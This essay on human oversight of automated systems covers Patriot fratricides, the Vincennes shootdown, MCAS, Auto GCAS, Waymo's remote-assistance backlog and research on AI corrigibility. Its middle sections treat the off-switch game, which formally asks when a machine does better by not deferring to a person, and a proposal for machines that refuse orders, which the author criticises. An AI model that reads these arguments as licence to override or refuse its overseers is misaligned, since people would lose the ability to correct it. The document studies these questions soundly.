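After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took over the decision to fire and had to approve every shot. This protected aircraft but left the batteries of little use against missiles. The Arms Control Association reports that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage the short-range missiles Iraq used. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much the change would have weakened the defense against them.

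Hawley also observed a later test of improved software, with a larger command centre to support the batteries. Errors like those of 2003 were still far too frequent. By 2017 the Army was teaching trainees to question Patriot's classifications, but it had not lengthened training much, and soldiers still left the job before they became really good at it.

### Training people to disagree with the machine

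Hawley recommends training crews on hard, unfamiliar cases instead of drills, so that they learn when to trust the machine and when to check it more closely. An employer can measure the result by planting errors. If a supervisor catches 29 planted errors in a row, her employer can be 95% confident that she catches more than 90% of errors like those. This probably overestimates how many she would catch in normal work, because people watch better when errors are frequent. The catch rate also doesn't measure needless interventions, so the test has to include cases in which the machine is right.

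Supervisors also need displays that show when the machine has changed information it gave them earlier. *Machine Failing* gives one reconstruction of how the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misjudged an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computer may have given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US Navy plane that was landing elsewhere. Sailors who looked up the old number would have seen a descending aircraft, which may be why several reported that the airliner was descending. On this account, an alert about the change of number would have helped them more than extra training.

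### One room of people for a thousand cars

Staff at driverless taxi companies oversee many cars and assist them on request. When the right action is unclear, a Waymo car sends a query to a remote "fleet response" agent, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Suppose such a service supports 1,000 cars, each car makes one request an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds to answer. That is 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to occupy 8.3 agents full-time, so a staff of 8 would slowly fall behind. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 9 seconds with 10 agents and between 1 and 2 seconds with 12.

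If requests rise twentyfold, the same calculation gives a requirement of about 167 people. With only 10 on duty, the service can answer 20 requests a minute, but each car now needs help after every three minutes of driving. Within ten minutes, more than 900 cars are standing still. The queue stops growing only because waiting cars generate no new requests. It settles with about 60 cars moving and 940 waiting, each for about 47 minutes.

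Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo describes it in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo does not say how many requests the cars sent or how many people were answering them, so outsiders cannot compare its staffing with the example above.

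At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge also slowed the company's hotline for emergency crews, delaying reports of its effects. Some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, notes that this is hard to fix if remote staff deal with each car separately. They may have to move one car before another can leave.

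Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right that the cars did roughly what Waymo had programmed them to do, but the rule that made them request human input was also a design decision. Waymo had introduced it out of caution when its fleet was small, and it had worked in smaller power cuts.

A company can keep reserve staff for a surge, but few could keep 150 people idle for a rare power cut. A company could instead limit its fleet, or order cars to park as soon as the queue passes a set length. Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over. It has since begun giving them information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

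That change gives the cars more discretion, so before Waymo lets them stop sending these questions to remote agents, it should have to show how often the agents answered "no".

### Whether the control means anything

Critics of autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", and the phrase has spread to cars and surgery. McCoy, Burkell and colleagues (2019), in *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships*, note that it has no agreed definition. The most developed one comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

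- *Tracking*: the machine's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the machine understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to press a button. A car without a driver could meet both, and a weapon whose operator approves every shot could fail both. Put as checks that an inspector could carry out, they might read:

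1. Change a fact that ought to change the decision, and see whether the machine acts differently.
2. Ask the supervisor to predict what the machine will do in ten difficult cases, and compare her answers with what it does.
3. Find out who knows the machine's worst weaknesses, and whether that person can restrict its use or warn those who operate it.

Patriot would have failed the first check in 2003 because its classification was not adapted to the weapons Iraq actually had. It would also have failed the third because the soldiers who fired did not know, as testers did, that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles.

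*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), an essay by a former Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, calls meaningful human control "ill-defined" and possibly a red herring. Pilots and drone operators under time pressure make many deadly mistakes, so their presence guarantees little. The essay proposes that senior people certify the target beforehand and that engineers prove the weapon identifies such targets better than humans do. This proposal resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's more than it first appears to, because they also look for control well before the weapon fires.

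### Can a supervision rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used in government decisions. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, and that the policies then do harm by letting an agency adopt a flawed system and point to the human as the safeguard. He argues that they also make it easier to blame that person. Green would require an agency first to justify using the algorithm, then to produce evidence that the proposed supervision works, and to submit both to public review.

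Patriot fits his description well. For about 20 years, the rules for such systems required "positive human control", a term that nobody clearly defined. Hawley writes that developers and users would say they met the requirement even if that meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

Even imperfect supervision catches some errors. McCoy and colleagues point out that people cope better than machines with unusual situations and make different mistakes, so human supervisors add a second check. Very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly when given a wrong suggestion. But a radiologist's supervision does not help if the hospital relaxes its other checks because of it, which is what Green fears.

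Other writers try to improve the rules. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that a supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that supervisors are unreliable and wants institutions to check them. Both proposals are compatible with Green's demand for evidence, and much of his criticism would not apply to a rule that followed them.

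Green studied government decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where an official may never learn that the software was wrong. A surgeon can often see within seconds that a robot has gripped the wrong tissue, so Green's pessimism about human oversight applies less to her. It applies almost fully to a Patriot crew that has ten seconds to judge a false track on the screen. In both cases, he is right that whoever relies on human oversight should have to prove that it works. A hospital that names the surgeon as a safeguard, for example, should first use planted errors to show how many of the robot's mistakes she catches.

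## Deciding who prevails when person and machine disagree

A surgeon who sees a robot about to clip the wrong duct can prevent it only if the robot's designers let her commands override its choices. Most rules for dangerous machines give people that priority, usually because someone has to answer for the result. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) offers a separate reason: people should accept a machine's output by default only in areas where it has proved reliable, and someone has to notice when it is working outside those areas or when signals contradict each other.

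This argument assumes that the person is right often enough when she and the machine disagree. The last word matters only in those cases, so a good overall record is not enough. Suppose a robot has to tell two ducts apart and gets them wrong in 10 of 1,000 operations. The surgeon, judging alone, gets them wrong in 50, including 2 of the robot's 10. They disagree in 56 operations, and she is right in only 8 of them. If her judgement always prevails, mistakes rise from 10 to 50.

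### What the last word is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the question mathematically. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the person but is unsure what would do so. If she never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good as acting at once, because she will stop the action only if it is harmful.

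In their model of a fallible person, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. A fixed error rate makes the arithmetic simpler. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*:

- Acting alone yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.
- Deferring yields 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 30 × *e* = 8 − 14*e*.

Deferring to the person is better if their error rate, *e*, is below about 43%, so even someone only slightly more accurate than a coin toss should make the final decision. If the machine's action is good with probability 0.99, acting alone yields 9.6 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.2*e*, so deferring is better only if the person errs in under 3% of cases.

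At both break-even points, a quarter of the actions she stops are harmful, because stopping a harmful action saves 30 and stopping a good one loses 10. She should therefore prevail if she is right in more than a quarter of the disagreements, or more than half if the two mistakes are equally bad. A more reliable machine makes either threshold harder to reach, because it leaves fewer harmful actions for her to stop. With the 99% machine, a supervisor who catches every harmful action does more harm than good if she also stops more than about 3% of the good ones.

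### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation needs an accurate estimate of the machine's reliability. Suppose the designers believe the machine is right 99% of the time, but it is really right 80% of the time, and the supervisor errs 10% of the time. By the designers' estimate, acting alone yields 9.6 and deferring yields 8.9, so acting alone looks better. At the machine's true reliability, acting alone yields 2 and deferring yields 6.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

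The model also assumes that waiting does not reduce the payoff. If the delay reduces it by 3, waiting is worthwhile only if the person errs in under 21% of cases, instead of 43%. If the delay reduces it by more than 6, waiting is not worthwhile even with a perfect supervisor. Some people should not have the switch at all, such as an unaccompanied toddler being driven to preschool, an example given by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

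A more surprising problem arises when the machine has information that the person lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a woman who wants help deleting files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the machine knows which of the two its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely:

| | Old code | New code |
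|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the machine always asks permission and cannot explain what it knows, her best policy is to approve code only on the new system, for an average gain of 1. If the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because she can infer from a request that the code is new. So even a perfectly rational person can do better when the machine does not always defer to her. But Garber and colleagues show that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision herself, though in practice she also needs time to take it in.

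Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot that infers what a fallible person really wants can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. This advantage depends on the robot having a good model of her, and they suggest that machines should err on the side of obedience. However, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a machine can respond to human control without being beneficial on balance, or be beneficial without responding to human control.

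### The *Vincennes*: a correct display that nobody read

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with some 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the airliner's seven minutes in the air from the surviving data tapes of Aegis, the ship's advanced air defence system.

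The *Vincennes* was firing at Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. A sailor who queried the airliner's transponder saw a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left the query aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's Aegis system never linked that code to the airliner.

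When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. His own console showed it climbing steadily, and it was above 12,000 feet when the captain fired. The officer advising the captain repeated the reports without checking the console in front of him. The captain had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes and was mostly watching the gunboats, on a large screen that could not display altitude.

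The investigators suspected "scenario fulfillment", the tendency Arkin mentions when he compares soldiers with machines. The rival explanation is a mix-up over the track number, which the computer had reassigned to a descending US jet. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, treats this explanation as established and writes that the captain asked about the old number. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, calls the mix-up only a possible explanation.

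The tapes support it a little. One sailor recalled a speed of 445 knots, which is closer to the 448 knots of the aircraft with the reused number than to the airliner's speed of about 380. But he also recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which fits the airliner, since it passed through that height as it fell, half a minute after the missiles hit.

The investigators thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied on Aegis alone, but that does not show that Aegis should have made the final decision. It could not identify types of aircraft, and US orders labelled everything that took off from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An aircraft at that range could also still attack while climbing. Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while the chairman of the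 Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it would have been decisive.

The software was right, however, about the one fact in dispute, and the crew could have known it. The chairman recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. Another remedy would be an alarm that sounds when a spoken report contradicts the radar, which would leave the decision with the captain.

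David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing and he detected no emissions typical of an F-14. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information. The ship's radar did provide better information, but the crew was not using it.

### MCAS: one sensor against two pilots

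On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called MCAS lowers the aircraft's nose when a sensor indicates it is pointing too high into the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a newly installed sensor on the left side of Lion Air Flight 610 differed from the one on the right by 21 degrees, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported. MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, pushed the nose down more than two dozen times in seven minutes, according to The Seattle Times. The captain brought it back up more than 20 times before the crew lost control, Anchorage Daily News (2019) reported. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, after MCAS again acted on a false reading.

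In principle, the pilots could have overridden MCAS by following a checklist procedure. But nobody had told them how to respond quickly if it malfunctioned, according to the Indonesian investigation described by the Los Angeles Times (2019). Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds (AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*), but this crew took longer.

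The investigators also blamed the airline, which had not grounded the aircraft after similar faults on its previous flight, and the first officer, who did not know the procedures well. These failings contributed to the crash, but they do not excuse the design. A pilot reversing the same command twenty times is strong evidence that something is wrong, and MCAS made no use of it.

Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors before it acts. It activates only once for each event, according to the regulator as quoted in Aviation Today (2020). Boeing's *737 Updates* adds that the software never commands more than the pilot can counteract with the control column, and that pilots can override it at any time. When the two sensors disagree, the software can't tell which one is wrong, so the safest response is to leave the flying to the pilot.

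### A machine that overrides pilots and saves them

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, also takes control away from pilots. It predicts the aircraft's path over a stored map of the terrain and pulls up when a crash is imminent. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, says it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. According to Defence Blog, the system works without any action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it.

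The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it saved two pilots within four months, pulling the first out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second". In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee who lost consciousness from g-forces and survived because the system flew the aircraft away from the ground.

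The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives totals of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The laboratory also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents.

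The 98% is a developer's estimate, and neither organisation gives a figure for needless activations. The individual rescues are more convincing, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would almost certainly have died. The Air Force has since extended the system to the F-35, and Weber (2024) writes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that it will eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

### Can stepping in make things worse?

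*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People and AI together usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The off-switch calculation predicts this pattern for fallible supervisors. But in most of the experiments people made judgements with an AI's advice, which is different from stopping a machine already moving.

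In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied interventions in a robot's movements, although only in simulation and with an AI model as the supervisor. The robot attempted kitchen tasks in 200 scenes. The supervisor watched through the robot's cameras and could reword its instructions or briefly take over its arm. The robot succeeded in 115 scenes alone and in 141 with the supervisor, because 37 failures became successes and 11 successes became failures.

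The supervisor had intervened in all 11 of the lost successes and had taken over the arm in nine of them. In three, the supervisor's corrective grasp missed, and a flaw in the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. In another, the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

The experiment does not show that the interventions caused all 11 losses. In a control run, the researchers removed the supervisor and repeated the original instruction at regular intervals. The robot failed in 19 of the scenes where it had succeeded alone, including all 11 that it lost under supervision. The robot probably succeeds only some of the time in some of those 11 scenes, and a supervisor has more reason to step in when a robot is struggling.

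Shen and colleagues also calculate when a supervisor improves the overall success rate. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time and the supervisor rescues 43.5% of its failures, as in this test, the supervisor can spoil only about 2% of the robot's successes before the overall rate falls. If the robot succeeds half the time, the same supervisor can spoil up to 43.5% of them. A hospital should therefore retest a supervisor whenever it installs a better robot, because the same interventions may then lower the success rate.

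### Machines that refuse orders

So far the machine has overruled people by acting. It can also refuse an order. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that machines sometimes should, provided that they give reasons and that people can overrule some of the refusals. The machine would check whether an order is feasible, safe, acceptable under law and ethics, and efficient. A user who insists would have to show that she has the authority and accept liability. The proposal sorts refusals as follows:

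| Reason for refusing | May the user insist? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
| It endangers the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

The rule about danger to others is well founded, because bystanders cannot consent to the risk. But the proposal does not apply this reasoning consistently. In one of its examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is wrong. The proposal's table would let a fraudster insist by accepting liability, even though the victims have not consented.

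Surgery does not fit the table either. The proposal mentions a robot that refuses a risky approach the surgeon considers necessary, and treats this as protecting the user. But the patient is the one in danger, so on a strict reading the surgeon could not insist even if the patient had agreed to the risk beforehand. A rule based on who bears the risk and whether they have agreed to it would handle both cases better.

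A harder objection is that the machine decides which row applies. If a car's software mistakes a plastic bag for a child, the car will not move and the passenger is not allowed to override it, even if a fire is approaching. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that machines are sometimes wrong and that human overrides bring dangers of their own. They are also unsure whether people should keep the power to overrule a machine's safety judgement. Their paper is a sketch, with no working system to test. Exchanging reasons also takes time that a driver or pilot may not have, so the approach suits a robot waiting for instructions much better than one already moving towards an artery.

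### When a machine may overrule a person

Auto GCAS and MCAS both push an aircraft's nose up or down against the pilot's wishes. Their differences suggest four conditions for letting any machine override its operator.

A machine's override of a person should prevent one narrow harm that the person almost certainly does not want. Hardly any pilot means to fly a working aircraft into the ground, so Auto GCAS does not have to infer the pilot's intentions. Blocking missile launches against climbing aircraft would not meet this condition, because a captain may have good reason to fire at one, so Aegis should warn the captain instead.

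The machine should also have at least two independent sources for the reading that triggers it, and should leave control to the person if those sources conflict. MCAS relied on only one. A forbidden zone that keeps a surgical tool away from an artery needs the same safeguard, because a robot that has lost track of the artery may block a safe movement and allow a dangerous one.

A machine that can override a pilot should act at the last moment that still leaves a safe margin. A pilot in a steep dive may be attacking a target and about to pull up, so an early override would interrupt many pilots who needed no help. As the aircraft nears the ground, the chance that the pilot will recover unaided falls towards zero, and so does the harm in overruling him. Once the danger has passed, the machine should return control and should not repeat the manoeuvre if the pilot keeps resisting it.

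Finally, the person needs a way to disable the override, and has to know that it exists. Nobody can find a switch during the last second before impact, so a pilot must be able to turn the system off beforehand or overpower it with the ordinary controls. Some people will disable a system that would have saved them. A fighter pilot who does so mostly risks his own life, but a driver who turns off automatic braking also endangers pedestrians, who have not agreed to the risk. A regulator could therefore reasonably let her overrule a single braking manoeuvre but require the system to turn back on for the next trip.

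## Writing the rules the machine must obey

A regulator who requires automatic braking to switch back on for each trip has set an external rule, which neither the driver nor the car's software may change. People live under such rules too. *Automated control and autonomy*, a chapter in an engineering book on robot ethics, notes that an autonomous person is free to choose but subject to the same laws as everyone else. A machine can be in the same position if someone writes rules it can follow.

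### Why outsiders should write some of the rules

A manufacturer knows its machine better than anyone and has to write most of the machine's rules. But a robotaxi company that alone decides how long its cars wait at a crossing is trading its passengers' time against the safety of pedestrians, who are not its customers. A legislature or regulator answers to pedestrians as well as passengers.

Outside rules make machines more predictable as well. A child crossing the road after getting off a school bus relies on every driver to stop, and she can't tell which company's software is driving. Outside rules also give testers a standard that the manufacturer can't change after a bad result. A camera on the side of a bus can record a violation without access to the car's code.

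But outsiders know less about the machine than its engineers do, and they change their rules slowly. A law that required a particular sensor could keep a better one off the road for years. Outsiders should usually specify what the machine must do, such as wait until a school bus's lights stop flashing, and let the engineers decide how.

### Precise rules and open standards

"Stop for a school bus with flashing red lights" is a precise rule, while "drive with due care" and "use proportionate force" are open standards. In *Rules versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while courts often decide what a standard required after someone has acted. Rules take more work to write, so they make the most sense for situations that come up often.

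A court can decide what "due care" required after an accident, but engineers must turn it into specific rules before the car drives. Suppose they write "no faster than 15 mph within 2 metres of a parked car". If a ball rolls out from between two parked cars, a careful driver slows to walking pace because a child may follow it, but a car doing 15 mph still complies. The engineers can add a rule about balls, but they would then need another for dogs. The limit also slows the car needlessly beside parked cars in a fenced depot with nobody in it.

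Translating a standard of careful driving into a fixed speed can also change how people judge an accident. Under the standard, a court can ask whether 15 mph was careful on that street that afternoon. If the law adopts 15 mph as the rule, any car driving at that speed counts as careful, whatever the conditions.

It is probably best to give the machine a numerical rule and keep a standard for judging whether the number was a good one. Britain's law uses a similar standard when it measures self-driving cars against careful and competent human drivers. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman wants to apply that comparison to each specific situation, which would stop a company from excusing dangerous behaviour around school buses by pointing to a good overall crash record.

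Even a precise rule depends on facts the machine has to establish. To obey the school-bus rule, a car must recognise the bus and its signals. In Texas it must also work out whether a barrier or median divides the road, because drivers on the far side of a divided road need not stop.

### Limits of place, time and task

Operating limits are the broadest kind of rule because they determine whether the machine may run. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines them for cars as the conditions a system is designed to work in, including geography, weather, time of day and whether certain kinds of traffic are present. A surgical robot's limits might allow it to hold tissue but not cut it.

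Enforcing a limit takes four steps:

1. The manufacturer or regulator lists the permitted conditions.
2. Engineers turn each condition into something the machine can check, such as a boundary on a map.
3. The machine checks the conditions before it starts and keeps checking while it runs.
4. If it is about to leave the permitted conditions, it begins its fallback early enough to finish safely.

The second step is much easier for some conditions than for others. A car needs only a clock to stay off the road before 9:30 am, and only a map and its own position to stay off a motorway. To stay out of roadworks, it has to recognise them, which it may do badly.

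On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 in California, after earlier fixes had failed to stop such incursions, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

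The ban covers far more than roadworks, so it also prevents many miles of safe driving. But a ban on entering roadworks would have added little, because the cars were already supposed to stay out of them and had failed to. The department wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction.

### Forbidden zones around an organ

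A forbidden zone applies the same idea on a scale of millimetres. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, describe the MAKO system for joint replacement, in which the surgeon guides a bone-cutting tool attached to a robotic arm. Before the operation, a scan provides a model of the bone, and a plan marks the volume the tool may cut. In the operating room, the system matches the model to the patient's bone. The surgeon then moves the tool freely inside the volume, but the arm resists when the tool reaches the edge.

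Yip and Das see little technical reason for a surgeon to hold the tool, and attribute the surgeon's role more to what US regulators considered safe to hand over to a robot. The boundary would work the same way if software moved the tool, so a hospital could give the robot more discretion inside the boundary without changing the rule that protects everything outside it.

The method suits bone because bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. Soft tissue moves, so the zone needs a margin. Suppose a robot must stay away from the main bile duct. Its estimate of the tool's position can be wrong by 2 mm, the tool travels 1 mm before it stops, and breathing shifts the duct by up to 4 mm. The boundary must therefore be 7 mm from the duct's expected position. If the cystic duct that the surgeon wants to cut is only 5 mm away, it lies inside the forbidden zone and the robot cannot cut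 it.

Engineers can shrink the margin by tracking the anatomy during treatment. CyberKnife, a robot that aims radiation at tumours, takes periodic X-rays and follows markers on the patient's vest to update the tumour's position as the patient breathes. Tracking is harder for a surgical robot because its own pulling and cutting also move the tissue.

### A safe following distance

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, replaces vague duties with formulas. The best-known formula turns "keep a safe distance" into a number of metres.

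The formula assumes a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes no harder than it is sure to manage. The minimum gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop, minus the distance the front car covers while stopping:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* is the front car's speed, *t* is the response time and *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration. The rear car brakes at *b* or more, and the front car at *B* or less. If the result is negative, no gap is needed.

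Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 metres per second squared and brakes at 4 or more, while the front car brakes at 8 or less.

- Before it responds, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second.
- It then needs 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

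The required gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. That is just over two seconds of driving, close to the gap many human drivers learn to keep. Whenever the gap falls below 43 metres, for instance because another driver cuts in, the car must brake until it is safe again.

Someone still has to make a value judgement when choosing the numbers in the formula. If the front car might brake at 10 metres per second squared, the required gap is 48 metres. A regulator who keeps the figure at 8 accepts some risk of collisions with cars that have unusually good brakes, in return for denser traffic and fewer drivers cutting in.

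The formula also relies on the car's sensors. If they measure the front car's speed as 23 metres per second when it is really 20, the car calculates a following distance of 35 metres, which is 8 metres too short. In the worst case it hits the stationary car in front at about 8 metres per second (18 mph), although by its own calculations it obeyed the rule throughout.

Designers can allow for an error of known size. If the front car's measured speed may be off by 3 metres per second in either direction, they can put the lowest plausible speed, 17 metres per second, into the formula, which raises the gap to 50 metres. But this doesn't help if the software fails to detect the front car.

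Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also requires caution where visibility is poor, as it was when a child came out from behind an SUV in Santa Monica. To apply that rule, someone has to decide how fast a hidden child might run. If they assume too high a speed, the car has to crawl past every parked van.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who argued that machines might obey the law of war better than soldiers, also designed a mechanism to make them do so. He, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described it in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). The name comes from the governor that limits the speed of a steam engine. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it works in stages:

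1. It collects the available evidence about the target and its surroundings.
2. It compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack breaks any of them, the governor blocks it.
3. It looks for an order or rule that requires force against this target. Without one, the weapon may not fire.
4. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that keeps expected civilian harm within an acceptable limit for that target. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

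In one simulation, based on a real event, an unmanned aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the rules protected cemeteries.

The third stage is the best part of the design because programmers cannot anticipate every situation, and an oversight at this stage usually leads the weapon to hold fire. But a real weapon has to identify a cemetery, whereas a simulation supplies that information. Similarly, the rule "do not attack anyone who is surrendering" is easy to write, but Arkin himself counted recognising surrender among the unsolved problems.

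The shooting down of the British Tornado in 2003 shows that a governor depends on the first stage being correct. A governor that received Patriot's false label and applied the crew's self-defence rules would have allowed the shot.

### A simple monitor for a complicated machine

The ethical governor is a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks each proposed action against fixed rules and can block it. In a car, the driving software might propose a path for the next few seconds. The monitor calculates whether the path keeps the required distance from other vehicles. If so, the car follows the path, and if not, the monitor makes the car brake.

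The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers can use a complicated controller that performs well, even if they can't prove it is safe, as long as a simple, reliable one can take over before the situation becomes unrecoverable. The following-distance check needs six numbers and a few lines of code. Engineers can prove it gives the right answer for every input, which nobody can do for a neural network with millions of parameters. If the monitor were as complicated as the driving software, engineers would need another monitor to check it.

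A simple monitor also remains useful when the driving software is updated. A retrained version may behave differently in ways nobody tested, but the monitor's rules stay the same, so it can still block a dangerous path.

A monitor that uses little information has the disadvantage of blocking many safe actions. If it can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, it will brake the car for both, risking a rear-end collision. Errors in the data it receives also affect its decisions. If it takes the front car's speed from the same software that overestimated it by 3 metres per second, it will approve the gap that is 8 metres too short. A monitor with its own sensor would be better. The Volvo emergency braking that Uber switched off before the Tempe crash could have provided such a separate check.

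Blocking an action can also be dangerous in itself, as it is when a ship under missile attack holds its fire.

### When rules conflict or run out

A self-driving car stuck behind a stopped delivery van on a narrow street may have to break one rule by crossing the solid center line or another by blocking the street. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Andrea Censi and colleagues propose handling such conflicts with a ranked rulebook. Software scores how badly each possible path would break each rule. It then compares the paths on the highest-ranked rule and uses lower-ranked rules only to break ties.

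| Option | Comes too close to a person? | Crosses the line? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | No | No | 10 minutes |
| Pass while the road is clear | No | Yes, by 20 metres | None |
| Pass while a cyclist approaches | Yes | Yes, by 20 metres | None |

If the rules rank in the order of the columns, the car waits behind the van, all day if necessary, because waiting keeps it entirely in its own lane. If avoiding delay ranks above staying behind the line, the car passes when the road is clear, but it may also cross the line to save three seconds behind a slow bus, so neither ranking matches what a sensible driver does.

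The better solution is to write an exception. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. With that exception, the car can pass the van without breaking a rule, and obeying the line can still rank above avoiding delay everywhere else. Common conflicts should be handled by exceptions like this, and rare ones by the ranking.

A rulebook can also have gaps. Potter reports that on 6 November 2026 a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. A human driver who has never seen this manoeuvre can guess that the police want everyone to stay behind them, but software may need a rule for it.

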